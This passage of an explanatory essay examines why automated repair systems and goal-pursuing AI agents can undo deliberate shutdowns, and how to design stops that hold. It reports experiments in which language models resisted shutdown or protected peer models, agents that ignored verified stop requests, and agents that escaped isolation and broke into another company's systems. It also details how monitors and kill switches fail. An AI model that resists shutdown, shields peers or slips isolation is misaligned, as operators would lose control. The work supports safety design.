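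The safety network also holds a recovery copy of the software that nobody can alter. Such a copy would have helped the developers who fought Robin Hood and Friar Tuck, since those programs survived a restart by altering the stored operating system. But nobody can add an instruction to stay off to this copy either, so a node that restarted from it would have to check somewhere else for a record of a deliberate stop.

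Updates present a similar problem. New software goes first to a small part of the data centre and then to one section at a time, and the system automatically restores the old version if power, temperature, errors or performance move outside their normal range. If operators send an update that turns off the repair software, and performance drops as faults accumulate, the system might reinstall the version that makes repairs. Operators should be able to turn off repair directly, without sending a software update.

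The independent command path is a slow radio link, physically separate from the fast links that carry customers' data. The data centre should still be able to receive emergency commands if the fast links are down for days. A stop command needs very little data, so the low speed would hardly matter. The path would also avoid part of Galaxy 15's problem, as long as it led to a different command unit from the one the fast links use.

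Limited ground station coverage might cause more delay. A satellite in low orbit is in view of any one ground station for only minutes at a time, so the operators would need many stations or relay satellites to reach it at any moment. The command also has to work on all eleven nodes and the service module. If each had an independent 99% chance of responding, all twelve would stop only about 89% of the time.

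### When two people have to agree

Turyshev requires two people or two authorities to approve the most drastic actions: taking satellites out of orbit, cutting power across much of the data centre, replacing the master keys and changing the basic software everywhere. This is a sensible protection against a mistake, a stolen password or a malicious employee, especially since a satellite that has burned up in the atmosphere can't be recovered.

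Requiring a second approval makes an urgent stop more likely to fail. If each of two approvers can independently respond in time on 95% of occasions, a stop that needs both is possible on only about 90% of occasions, while a stop that either can order alone is possible on 99.75%. Emergency stops on factory machines must work with a single human action.

The list groups cutting power with taking a satellite out of orbit, although only removal from orbit is always permanent. If processors stop while cooling and communications continue, operators can usually start them again. One person could reasonably have the authority to order such a pause, with a second approval required for anything irreversible. Turyshev's rule applies to "broad power isolation", so it might already allow one person to shut down a single node. If so, that person could perhaps stop all ten in turn without a second approval,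 which would be useful in an emergency but largely defeat the purpose of requiring one.

A larger system would need more approvals. A one-gigawatt data centre would require about 400,000 maintenance operations a year and up to 25 tonnes of cargo a day, and Turyshev warns against placing the whole system under one hierarchy of credentials. Separate credentials would keep one stolen key from disabling everything. But no single pair of approvers could then stop the whole data centre, so its operators would have to know in advance who controlled each part and how to reach them all in time.

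## Could a data centre maintained by robots still be shut down?

People can shut down a data centre on the ground by walking in and cutting the power, which they can't do in orbit. This works however good the repair robots are, as long as people control the power, although the programs the data centre was running may continue elsewhere. The robots aren't very good yet, and the repair systems most likely to undo a shutdown without human help are software.

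### Microsoft's plan for repairs without tickets

When a part fails in a large data centre, software usually detects the fault and creates a ticket for a technician to fix it. Most physical repairs take days, and urgent ones take hours. Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, proposed that the software running a service should schedule its own repairs without a ticket and direct the robots that carry them out, which might cut the wait to minutes. Hong and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft Research, added the idea of a service that controls its own repairs. The use of robots in data centres was older, and Meta had started a robotics team in 2019, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics*.

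They began with the network because its links fail often. Technicians treat a faulty link in stages. First they unplug the transceiver, a small device that converts between electrical signals and light, and plug it back in after a few seconds. If the link fails again, they clean the transceiver and the end of the fibre cable. Next they replace the transceiver and the cable, and finally the switch or network card that the link plugs into.

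Microsoft's prototype robots handled the first two stages. One had a gripper that could slip between cables and pull out a transceiver. Another separated the transceiver from its cable, inspected and cleaned both, and put them back together. The two robots could do the whole job in a few minutes, but a person had to help if the parts still weren't clean.

This routine would handle a deliberately disabled link badly. Suppose an operator isolates a server by turning off its port in the switch's settings. Replugging and cleaning don't restore the link, so the repair system replaces the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the switch. If the new switch arrives with all its ports turned on, the robots will have discarded a working transceiver, cable and switch, and put the server back online.

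Hong and colleagues adapted the levels that engineers use for driverless cars. Above level 0, where technicians do everything by hand, they describe four stages of automation:

1. Technicians operate machines that help them.
2. Robots do particular tasks under supervision or by remote control.
3. Robots do whole jobs from start to finish with limited supervision.
4. Robots do every repair without supervision.

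In 2024 they were exploring robots between levels 2 and 3, and they thought a whole self-maintaining data centre was "many years away". At level 4, the halls could hold equipment more densely because nobody would have to work in them, and staff would oversee the robots from elsewhere on the site. Somebody who wanted to pull out a plug might find no aisle leading to it, so the power switches would have to be somewhere people could still reach.

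### What Meta's robots could do in 2026

TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by WIRED, which interviewed current and former Meta workers. Since June 2025, Meta has been testing two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, on network cables in Altoona, Iowa. At its Prometheus site in Ohio, ABB machines unplug components and plug them back in. Meta is also testing a Kinova arm that turns servers off and on again, and has a simpler device that presses the power button on a Mac Mini when someone sends a remote command.

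The Watney robots work under human supervision and are slower than technicians. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't do the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems need. Even its inventory robots, which have an easier job, have trouble with corners and cables. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

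The inventory robots also have greyscale cameras, which can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. If a repair robot had the same cameras, a red lamp meaning "switched off on purpose" would be no use.

One Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable robot could eventually eliminate up to 80% of the workload in some roles. The headline of TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* broadens this to robots replacing up to 80% of "human workload", without mentioning particular roles. The robot is still being tested, and Techstrong.it points out that Meta never issued the figure as a projection. A Meta spokesperson said the company needs "more workers, not fewer".

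Laboratory results suggest why progress is slow. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the chip company Analog Devices in which a robot had to unplug a fibre cable, brush its end on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. The best version had a combined success rate of 76% for grasping and inserting the cable, on a board where every other port was empty. At that rate, a robot would get through ten cables in a row only about 6% of the time.

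A real switch can hold 96 transceivers, with cables crossing in front of them. *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*, by Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, describes a robot that models the cables in three dimensions and pushes them aside to reach the right transceiver. The researchers limited it to a single row of cables with some free space between them. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* describes less delicate jobs, such as patrolling for leaks and hot spots, as the most promising near-term uses of robots in working data centres.

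The robots in these trials work on servers and network links, not on one another. But if the software that directs the robots runs on the servers they repair, the robots and servers keep each other working, and the building as a whole maintains itself.

### Which repairs already happen without people

The fastest way to recover from a server failure is to run the server's programs on another machine. Software such as Kubernetes routinely does this without human help, often within minutes of a server failing to respond. This can easily undo a shutdown if an operator turns off the server but doesn't change the instruction to run its programs.

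AI agents that repair networks are newer. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system in use at a major cloud provider. One agent classifies an incident, a second works out the likely cause and plans a repair, a third carries out the plan, and a fourth checks the result. For approved types of incident, they do all this without a person. Malik reports that they resolve more than 90% of well-understood failures, in minutes instead of hours, and make an unnecessary repair in less than 5% of cases.

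Other companies give their agents less freedom. *First Demonstration of Multi-Agent LLM System for Million-Scale Optical Link Management* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-week test of agents on millions of optical links at the Chinese technology company Baidu. The agents predicted and diagnosed faults and reduced incidents by more than 60%, but they only suggested remedies, and people reviewed critical operations. Agents like these are less likely to reverse a shutdown by themselves, though they might persuade a technician to do it.

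It is hard to know how often an agent would mistake a deliberate stop for a fault. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) criticises earlier work on network-repair agents for testing them only on incidents where a fault exists and the report describes it accurately. A switch that somebody turned off on purpose has no fault, so those tests would not cover it. Malik counts unnecessary repairs, but deliberate shutdowns are presumably a tiny share of ordinary incidents, so the agents could get every one of them wrong and still keep their overall error rate below 5%.

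Faster repair would also make it much harder for operators to shut down equipment that agents keep repairing. Five-hour repairs barely delayed the shutdown in the earlier four-unit example. But if agents repaired four network devices in three minutes each, operators who disabled one every 10 minutes would need about 12 hours on average to have all four down at the same time. Even then, agents running on other computers could start restoring the devices.

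Some of the system's safeguards would help the operators. The system limits how often the agents can act and how many devices they can work on at once, which also caps the combined repair rate. If too many repairs fail, it can switch to only giving advice and leave the repairs to people. Malik also treats frequent human overrides as a reason to review the agents' authority. However, the agents automatically reverse their own changes if the network's health gets worse. An operator who told an agent to shut down part of the network might therefore see it turn everything back on, because a shutdown looks much like a change that went badly.

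Robots are the slowest of these repairers and still need the most supervision. But a robot could reconnect a cable that somebody has pulled out, which software can't do. A person who disconnects a server by hand can currently assume it will stay disconnected until another person reconnects it. Robots that replug cables and press power buttons would make that assumption unsafe.

### Following the power through a building

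Suppose an operator has to stop an AI model that is running in one building. She can cut it off at several points, from the program itself to the building's electricity supply:

| What she cuts | What stops | What could start it again |
|---|---|---|
| The job, in the scheduler that assigns work to servers | One program | A rule that retries failed jobs, or other software that enforces the old instruction |
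| Power to a server | Everything on it except its management controller | A remote command from a person or an agent, or a robot pressing the button |
| Power to a rack | All its servers and their controllers | A remote command, if the rack's outlets accept one, or somebody closing the breaker |
| Power to a room, with the emergency power-off | The room's computers, and often their cooling | Somebody resetting the system and turning the power back on |
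| The grid supply alone | Almost nothing at first | Batteries at once, then generators |
| The generators, then the grid supply | The whole building, once the batteries run down | Somebody reconnecting either supply |

A management controller is a small separate computer that stays on while the server is off, so staff can start the server remotely. Repair software can send the same start command. Cutting power to the rack turns off the controllers too, but staff often set servers to start automatically when power returns, so one person who switches a breaker back on could restart a whole rack by accident.

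The emergency power-off is usually a button near a computer room's exit that firefighters can press before they go in. It has to disconnect the room's backup batteries as well as the mains, or the computers would keep running. The button works quickly, but programs lose unsaved work, and it may cover only one of many rooms. Some data centres don't have the button, because electrical codes often allow other arrangements and people have caused expensive outages by pressing it accidentally.

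An emergency power-off wouldn't stop a mobile robot, because the robot carries its own battery. It could keep working until it needed to recharge, and if its arm could reach the breakers, it might turn the power back on. The building's emergency stop should therefore cover the robots too, just as a mine's all-stop should cover a robot that repairs the trucks.

Cutting the grid supply may be the least effective option, though it seems the most drastic. Backup systems respond to a loss of voltage in the same way whether a storm or a utility worker caused it. The batteries take over immediately, and the generators typically start within seconds. Many sites store enough fuel for a day or two and can order more, so the computers could keep running for as long as fuel deliveries continued.

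To stop the building this way, the operator has to lock out the generators first and then disconnect the grid. The batteries typically last for minutes, which gives the servers a little time to save their work and shut down. She also needs to know whether the batteries power the cooling as well as the computers, because without cooling the servers will heat up while they finish.

If she has time, she can avoid most of these problems by starting at the top of the table. She turns off the repair agents and cancels the job, then shuts down the servers and racks, and leaves the cooling until last.

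### When the work moves to another region

Cloud companies group their data centres into regions, often hundreds of kilometres apart, so that a flood or power failure in one place doesn't take a service offline. If a region stops responding, other software sends its users to the regions that still work. Users may therefore not notice when an operator shuts down an entire building.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 copies running in each of three regions, and each copy is 60% busy. The operator shuts down one region. Its users move to the other two, where each copy is now 90% busy. If an autoscaler is set to keep copies 60% busy, it starts 50 more in each remaining region, provided there are enough free servers. The service again has 300 copies, all of them now in buildings where the operator may have no authority.

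Cutting the building's network connection instead could be worse. The other regions would treat the building as lost and replace its copies, while the originals might keep running inside it. The Xerox worm doubled this way when somebody disconnected its cable.

Training a large AI model is usually easier to stop than serving one to users. The processors used for training exchange data constantly, so they normally need to be close together on a very fast network, and shutting down their building halts the training. But engineers regularly save copies of the partly trained model in case of a crash. If another site has a saved copy and enough processors, somebody could resume training there. Software with permission to start jobs at both sites could do this automatically.

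To stop a service everywhere, the operator has to change the instruction under which every region runs it, then check each region for copies that are still running. The power switches in one building can't stop it everywhere. Power switches are most useful when the changed instruction fails or the repair software doesn't follow it, and the operator then needs somebody at every site to use them.

### Are human technicians a safeguard?

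As long as data centres depend on human technicians, the technicians can refuse to repair them. One argument against repair robots is that they would remove this last check. If a company, or an AI system that had escaped the company's control, kept dangerous machines running, technicians could stop replacing broken parts. They wouldn't need a button or a password, and no software could override their decision. Keeping the machines running would also require many people to cooperate, so no single official or stolen credential could guarantee that repairs continued.

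This check might work fairly quickly on the most demanding AI systems. Hong and colleagues point out that a single failed network link can take a significant fraction of an AI cluster offline, because spare links for every processor would cost too much. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 links that last five years on average. More than five will fail per day, and nearly 40 will be down after a week without repairs. A training job that needs almost all of the cluster's processors might stop within days.

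Technicians are also useful because they are on site. They know which rack is which, may notice a problem before a remote operator does, and can cut the power by hand. If robots do the routine work for ten years, a company may have few people left who could find the right breaker in an emergency.

But most systems would last much longer than that training job. A chatbot can run on many separate groups of servers, so each failure removes only a little of its capacity. Without repairs, that capacity would shrink slowly, as it would in an orbital data centre that gets no new parts. Refusing to fix the servers therefore wouldn't help in an emergency.

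Technicians also have to know that something is wrong before they can refuse to make repairs. A repair ticket lists the location of a faulty part and the work it needs, but usually not what the server is doing, and a server running a dangerous program looks like any other. The company could also replace people who refused. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* (2026) cites an estimate that an AI data centre employs between 15 and 300 people, so the company might not need many replacements.

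People would still control the electricity, cooling, fuel and new parts after robots took over the repairs. Meta's plans suggest this will be true for some time. It is testing robots on cables and servers, but it is also starting programmes to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year. An electrician who can lock out the generators and open the main breaker can stop the building in minutes, which technicians couldn't do by refusing to replace cables.

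That reply holds only if the robots and repair agents can't reverse what the electrician does. Meta's tests already include robots that cut power to equipment, and a company might later automate the main breakers too, to restore power sooner after an outage. Keeping those breakers under human control would do more to preserve people's ability to shut down the data centre than keeping people to plug in cables.

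The remaining staff would also need controls that stop many machines at once. Fifteen employees working 40-hour weeks are only enough to have three or four on site around the clock. If three of them each took two minutes to switch off a rack, they would need almost seven hours for 600 racks, even if no robot turned any back on.

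## What changes when the machines pursue goals of their own?

In nearly every case so far, machines undid a deliberate stop because they couldn't distinguish it from a breakdown. A machine with goals of its own might know that a stop is deliberate and still have a reason to prevent it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls such a system an agent, which roughly means that it has goals and beliefs about the outside world and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals.

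If the technician in the basement announces an hour ahead that she will switch off pump A, B's controller does nothing until A stops. An agent in charge of B could act during that hour, perhaps by arguing that the basement will flood. Operators could use this difference as a rough test by announcing a stop they don't intend to carry out. A repair loop will ignore the announcement, but an agent may change its behaviour. An agent that suspected a test might also do nothing, so a lack of reaction wouldn't prove much.

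### Why an agent might protect its peers

Staying in operation is the standard example of a goal that helps achieve almost any other goal. A robot digging a trench, for example, won't finish if someone switches it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that even agents that don't value their own survival would often care about it as a means to something else.

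The same reasoning applies to an agent's peers. Suppose an agent controls one of two robots that are moving steel beams too heavy for either alone. It expects a 95% chance of finishing the job if its partner keeps running, and a 5% chance if somebody switches the partner off. The agent therefore has a strong reason to keep its partner running, even if it places no value on the partner's survival.

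If an identical robot is standing by, the agent might still have a 93% chance of finishing without its partner, so it has almost no reason to protect that partner. Redundancy can therefore make a group harder to stop while giving each agent less reason to defend any one member. The agent's reason also ends once the last beam is in place, unless the task is open-ended, such as keeping a site clear. A repair loop, by contrast, restores a peer whether or not the task needs it.

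This argument shows what would help the agent finish its task, but not what the agent will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that agents have several goals and don't always pursue one at the expense of the rest. If the robot's controller also aims to follow its operators' instructions, that aim might outweigh its goal for the beams.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that a request to stop carries information. His dog would prefer to eat what it finds in the street, but prefers to drop it once he tells it to. Likewise, an agent that learns its operators want its partner shut down may conclude that the partner is dangerous and that finishing their job together would do harm.

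Thorstad's reply works only if the agent cares about that harm. An agent that cared about nothing but beams would learn from the request only that it had less time. Thorstad thinks people who expect agents to resist shutdown in a catastrophe need to show that agents would care so little about human wishes, and haven't yet shown it. But operators who can't inspect an agent's goals can't assume that it does care about human wishes either.

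### When an agent has a reason to accept a stop

An agent might let people switch it off if it is uncertain about what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models an assistant that accounts for possible error in its estimate of an action's value. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide.

For example, suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the assistant's owner. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the owner to decide is worth 5 if the owner always allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. If the owner decides correctly with probability *p*, waiting is worth 8*p* − 3, which is better than acting at once if *p* is above 62.5%. An assistant that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting.

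*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the game to two agents. Each can act alone or ask a person to choose for it. An outcome is stable if neither agent could do better by changing its own choice. The pair is corrigible, or open to human correction, if the only stable outcome is for both to ask.

If the two agents can't interfere with each other, they are more willing to ask the person when the person's judgement is more reliable. But if they are unsure whether their interests conflict, an agent can in some cases become less willing to accept supervision as the supervisor gets better, a result Dable-Heath and colleagues call counterintuitive. They find a range of beliefs for which both agents still ask, so a designer could try to keep the agents' beliefs within that range. The model is very small, with two ordinary actions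 per agent, and the person chooses between those actions instead of switching anything off. Still, it is a warning that two agents that would each accept supervision when acting alone may not accept it when acting together.

### Learning from interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from numerical rewards, and interruptions affect those rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to get outside, a trip therefore earns 0.5 on average. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner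 would rather it fetched boxes.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as something that happens in its surroundings. Their scheme has three parts:

- a rule, *I*, that detects when somebody is calling for an interruption
- a policy for the agent to follow while interrupted, such as standing still
- a probability, *θ*, that the agent obeys the call

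An agent is safely interruptible if *θ* can rise towards 1 while its ordinary policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of values, *Q*, for each action in each situation. After every step, they move the value of the last action towards a target:

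- **Q-learning:** *r* + *γ* × (the value of the best next action)
- **Sarsa:** *r* + *γ* × (the value of the next action the agent actually takes)

Here *r* is the reward and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. If somebody forces the warehouse robot to stop outside, Q-learning still values the trip by the box the robot could have carried, while Sarsa values it by the forced stop. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't, but that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it replaces the forced action in its target with one drawn from the ordinary policy.

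The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that never stops trying every action. To keep trying them all, the agent has to ignore some interruptions. One of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules sets *θ*, the probability that the agent obeys an interruption, to 1 − *c*/log *t* after *t* steps. With *c* = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller *c* reduces this, but an operator in an emergency would want an agent that obeys every time.

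Safe interruptibility also concerns only what an agent learns from being interrupted. But a language model can read about a planned shutdown in a message without having been interrupted before. Orseau and Armstrong leave announced interruptions, such as a stop at 2 a.m. every night, for later work.

### When one vehicle's interruption teaches another

In a group, an agent can learn from interruptions to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical case of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. The cars earn rewards for speed and lose some for getting too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is very close, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow closely,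 since the penalty is smaller than the reward it would lose by being slowed down. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he is afraid to brake with Bob's car so close, even though his brakes work.

Nobody ever interrupted Bob's car. Giving each car a learning method that is safe for a single agent therefore doesn't solve the problem.

A simplified example, based on a game that El Mhamdi and colleagues use in a proof, shows how this happens. A driverless truck and a driverless loader each choose between a north pit and a south pit, and both earn 1 point if they choose the same one. The loader goes north on 90% of trips and tries the south pit on the rest. Operators then begin interrupting the loader on half of its trips, which sends it to the south pit. The truck sees only its own choices and rewards:

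| Truck's choice | Average reward without interruptions | Average reward with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| South | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The truck learns to go south. If the interruptions end and the loader keeps behaving as before, the truck will miss the loader 90% of the time until it learns to go elsewhere.

Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't carry over easily to groups, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and groups of learners may never settle on one. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that interruptions leave each step of learning undistorted. A group has dynamic safe interruptibility if it meets two conditions:

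1. The agents still try every combination of actions in every situation infinitely often, even as *θ* rises to 1.
2. Given the agents' current values, the situation and the action, the chance of each possible update is the same whatever *θ* is: P(*Q*ₜ₊₁ | *Q*ₜ, *s*, *a*, *θ*) = P(*Q*ₜ₊₁ | *Q*ₜ, *s*, *a*).

The truck fails the second condition because its reward for going north depends on how often operators interrupt the loader. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that groups can meet both conditions in either of two ways if they explore enough and use a suitable learning rule, such as Q-learning.

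One approach is for each agent to observe what all the others do. The truck then keeps separate values for "both north" and "truck north, loader south". These values are always 1 and 0, and interruptions change only how often each pair comes up. However, the truck has to guess where the loader will go, and if it guesses from the loader's past trips, interruptions still affect its choices.

The other approach is to tell every agent whenever someone interrupts any of them, and have them all ignore that step. The truck then learns only from trips on which nobody interrupted the loader, and its estimates return to 0.90 and 0.10. This signal has much the same function for a learning agent as a deliberate-stop record has for a repair loop.

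Discarding steps can mislead the agents if the choice of which steps to discard depends on how they turned out. If operators marked every trip that ended in a skid as interrupted, those trips would be discarded and the truck would learn that skids never happen. The proof avoids this problem because interruptions in its model depend on the situation before the step, not on its result.

These results apply to agents that use lookup tables, see the whole situation and don't communicate with one another. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks, which most current AI systems use, for later work. Even with these simpler agents, interruptions may push a group towards one of several possible habits.

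### What counts as shutdown for a group?

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, ask what it means to shut down a system that can send its code to another system before it turns off. They suggest that shutdown might mean the system no longer exerts control over its environment. By that standard, a program hasn't shut down if a copy is running elsewhere, even if its original computer is off. An inactive stored copy exerts no control, but a person or another machine could start it later.

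A self-driving car can't safely just stop steering, so Critch and Krueger broaden the idea of shutdown to include a safe handover of control to people or other AI systems. For machines that cover for one another, this comes close to the definition of failover. If operators stop an agent because its work is harmful and a peer takes over the same work, the shutdown has failed even though the handover went smoothly. The definition of a safe handover needs to cover what the new controller may do, as well as who it is.

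Stopping only some of a group of machines can be more dangerous than stopping none. Critch and Krueger compare this to a strike by the world's air traffic controllers while pilots keep taking off. Takeoffs are normally safe only because the controllers are working. Driverless mines avoid a similar danger by making trucks stop when they lose contact with the control system.

Stopping all the machines at once can also be dangerous, just as a hospital can manage with one doctor out sick but not with all of them out. A procedure that safely shuts down each machine on its own therefore has to be tested on the whole group as well. Critch and Krueger describe these problems without offering solutions.

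Some theoretical work on shutdown deals with agents that create new agents. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) requires that people be able to shut down any sub-agent an agent builds, and that any successor also accept shutdown. These requirements wouldn't cover two agents that different companies built and that later came to depend on each other.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) treats an off switch as working if the assistant, after waiting and receiving an order to turn off, enters an "absorbing" off state, a mathematical term for a state that a system never leaves. A peer that can restart the assistant would break that assumption, even if the assistant obeyed perfectly.

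Making an agent indifferent to its own shutdown may not make it indifferent to a peer's. Thorstad describes a method by Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, but to do as well as they can in whatever time they have. If a partner would help such an agent achieve more before it stops, the agent still has a reason to keep the partner running.

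Mutual maintenance could also help operators. Thorstad lists the conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent in 2015. One is a tendency to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons. Machines that kept one another's off switches working would be easier to shut down than machines that nobody maintained.

### What staged tests can and can't show

In 2026, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reported experiments in which language models acted to prevent other models from being shut down, although nobody had told them to. The instrumental argument doesn't easily explain this, because protecting the other model went against the task the user had set. Whatever the cause, designers can no longer assume that a model will let its peers be shut down just because nobody has told it to interfere.

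In a staged test, researchers choose the situation and give the model an opportunity to interfere with a shutdown, so the results don't show how often deployed machines would interfere. Small changes in wording can also greatly change the results. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that continuing would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

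A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that much of the resistance came from unclear instructions, and notes that no serious harm was at stake. This is more reassuring for operators who can word a stop instruction carefully in advance than for someone typing one in a hurry.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested more ordinary conditions by inserting stop requests into recordings of AI agents doing programming work and having seven models continue from there. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' work. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7%. Some models confirmed that a request was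 genuine and still carried on, often to finish the job.

Those rates are far below the 88% to 95% in the maths experiment, but they matter more in a group, as missed stop commands do. If 100 agents each had an independent 1.4% chance of not complying, all of them would stop only about 24% of the time. But copies of one model might tend to refuse together, so the chances may not be independent.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The estimates averaged at least 0.95 for the standard programming tasks but 0.79 for the developers' recordings, about the same as for transcripts of real use. Recordings like these are therefore a better guide than the standard tasks to how deployed agents behave.

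These tests still leave out the behaviour that matters most here, because the agents had no peers to protect and no way to influence whether anyone sent the request. Even if an agent could have talked its operator out of sending it, the tests would have scored that agent as fully compliant. They also covered only goals that the task gave the agents, not goals the agents might have acquired in training.

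### Which safeguards need the machines' cooperation?

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test found a way to communicate. Perez recounts that 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer was grading them, so they don't seem to have been trying to protect one another from shutdown. But the incident shows that designers can't rely on agents staying separate just because they are meant to.

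Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible or needing them to obey any command. But its defences protected only its own systems and couldn't switch the agents off at OpenAI, which traced the activity to the agents four days later.

Safeguards against machines that protect one another differ in how much they ask of the machines:

| Safeguard | What it needs from the machines |
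|---|---|
| A stop request | They have to obey it |
| Uncertainty about what people want | They have to stay uncertain and trust people's judgement |
| Safe interruptibility | They have to keep using a learning method that ignores interruptions |
| A deliberate-stop record that peers consult | The peers have to respect it |
| A locked breaker, or a lease that separate hardware enforces | Nothing, if they can't reach or alter it |
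| Withholding spare parts | Nothing, if they can't make or obtain parts themselves |

For an ordinary repair loop, the record may be enough, because a working controller has no reason to ignore it. An agent with its own goals might have a reason, so operators also need a way to stop it that it can't control. Even safeguards that work without the machines' cooperation depend on people. For example, if an agent persuades the technician that the basement is about to flood, she may unlock the breaker.

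## How can repair be designed so that a stopped machine stays stopped?

Designers have five ways to keep a repair loop from undoing a deliberate stop. They can record the stop, have operators stop the repairers first, put a time limit on permission to run, keep something essential out of the machines' reach, or limit how much the machines may restore. Each makes the system somewhat less reliable, because it blocks or delays repairs that people would have wanted.

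We can compare them using an imagined fleet of ten service robots that look after a remote solar farm. Robots 1 to 8 clean the panels. Robots 9 and 10 have arms, and they swap parts and switch stopped robots back on, including each other.

### A record that every repairer has to check

A repairer checks for a record that a machine was stopped deliberately before restarting, replacing or upgrading it, and leaves the machine alone if it finds one. A useful record identifies the machine and the person who stopped it, includes the time and a serial number, and has a digital signature that the repairer can check.

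Docker, a common tool for running programs in packages called containers, offers a simple way to keep a stopped program off, without signatures. Docker's *Start containers automatically* describes two settings, "always" and "unless-stopped". Under both, a container stays off after someone stops it by hand. But when Docker restarts, "always" starts the container again, while "unless-stopped" leaves it off. An operator who tested only the stop wouldn't notice the difference until Docker restarted.

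Factories have a similar problem with people, since a worker might start an idle machine while a mechanic has her arm inside it. Under the American rule on lockout and tagout, reproduced on eCFR, the mechanic cuts off the machine's energy by opening a breaker or closing a valve, then locks the breaker or valve in that position. If it can't take a lock, she attaches a tag with a warning such as "Do Not Start".

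A record that a machine was stopped on purpose is like a warning tag, because it works only if every repairer reads and obeys it. OSHA's lockout/tagout rule requires employers to teach workers that tags don't physically restrain anything and "may evoke a false sense of security". Under the same rule, a push button or selector switch doesn't count as a way to isolate a machine from its energy source.

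Some details of the rule would work well for records too:

- Each lock shows who applied it, and normally only that person may remove it. If she isn't there, her employer has to confirm that she has left the site, try to contact her, and make sure she knows before she resumes work.
- When a crew works on one machine, each worker adds a personal lock, and the machine can't start until the last one is off. Two people who stop a robot for different reasons likewise need two records. If the software stores only a single yes or no, the first person to finish will release the robot for both.
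- After locking the machine off, the worker tries the start button to check that nothing happens, then returns it to "off".

A record that a machine should stay stopped can be lost when a computer restarts, or when a robot replaces the module that stored it. Keeping one copy on the machine and another in a central store guards against both. The record should also cover the machine's place in the system, since a record that named only one part wouldn't apply to its replacement.

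Designers must decide what a repairer should do when it can't reach the store. If it continues making repairs, a broken connection can lead it to restart a machine that is recorded as stopped. If it waits, a store that is unavailable 0.1% of the time blocks all repairs for about nine hours a year. Waiting is usually better, except for machines such as cooling pumps that may be dangerous to leave off.

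A saboteur could switch off the whole fleet with a forged stop record or restart it with a forged release. Signatures prevent this if the robots can check them but can't make them. Someone could still resend an old, genuine release, so each release should include the serial number of the stop it ends.

Records can also be out of date. This kind of error caused a long outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, in October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes three programs that keep a list of network addresses current by applying a series of plans. Each program checks once, before it begins, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. One program ran so slowly that another applied a much newer plan after that check, and the slow program then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The other program's clean-up deleted the old plan, which removed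 every address for the service, and the automation couldn't repair the damage.

A repair robot could make the same mistake if it checked for a stop record when it accepted a job and then spent an hour fetching parts. It should check again just before it restores power.

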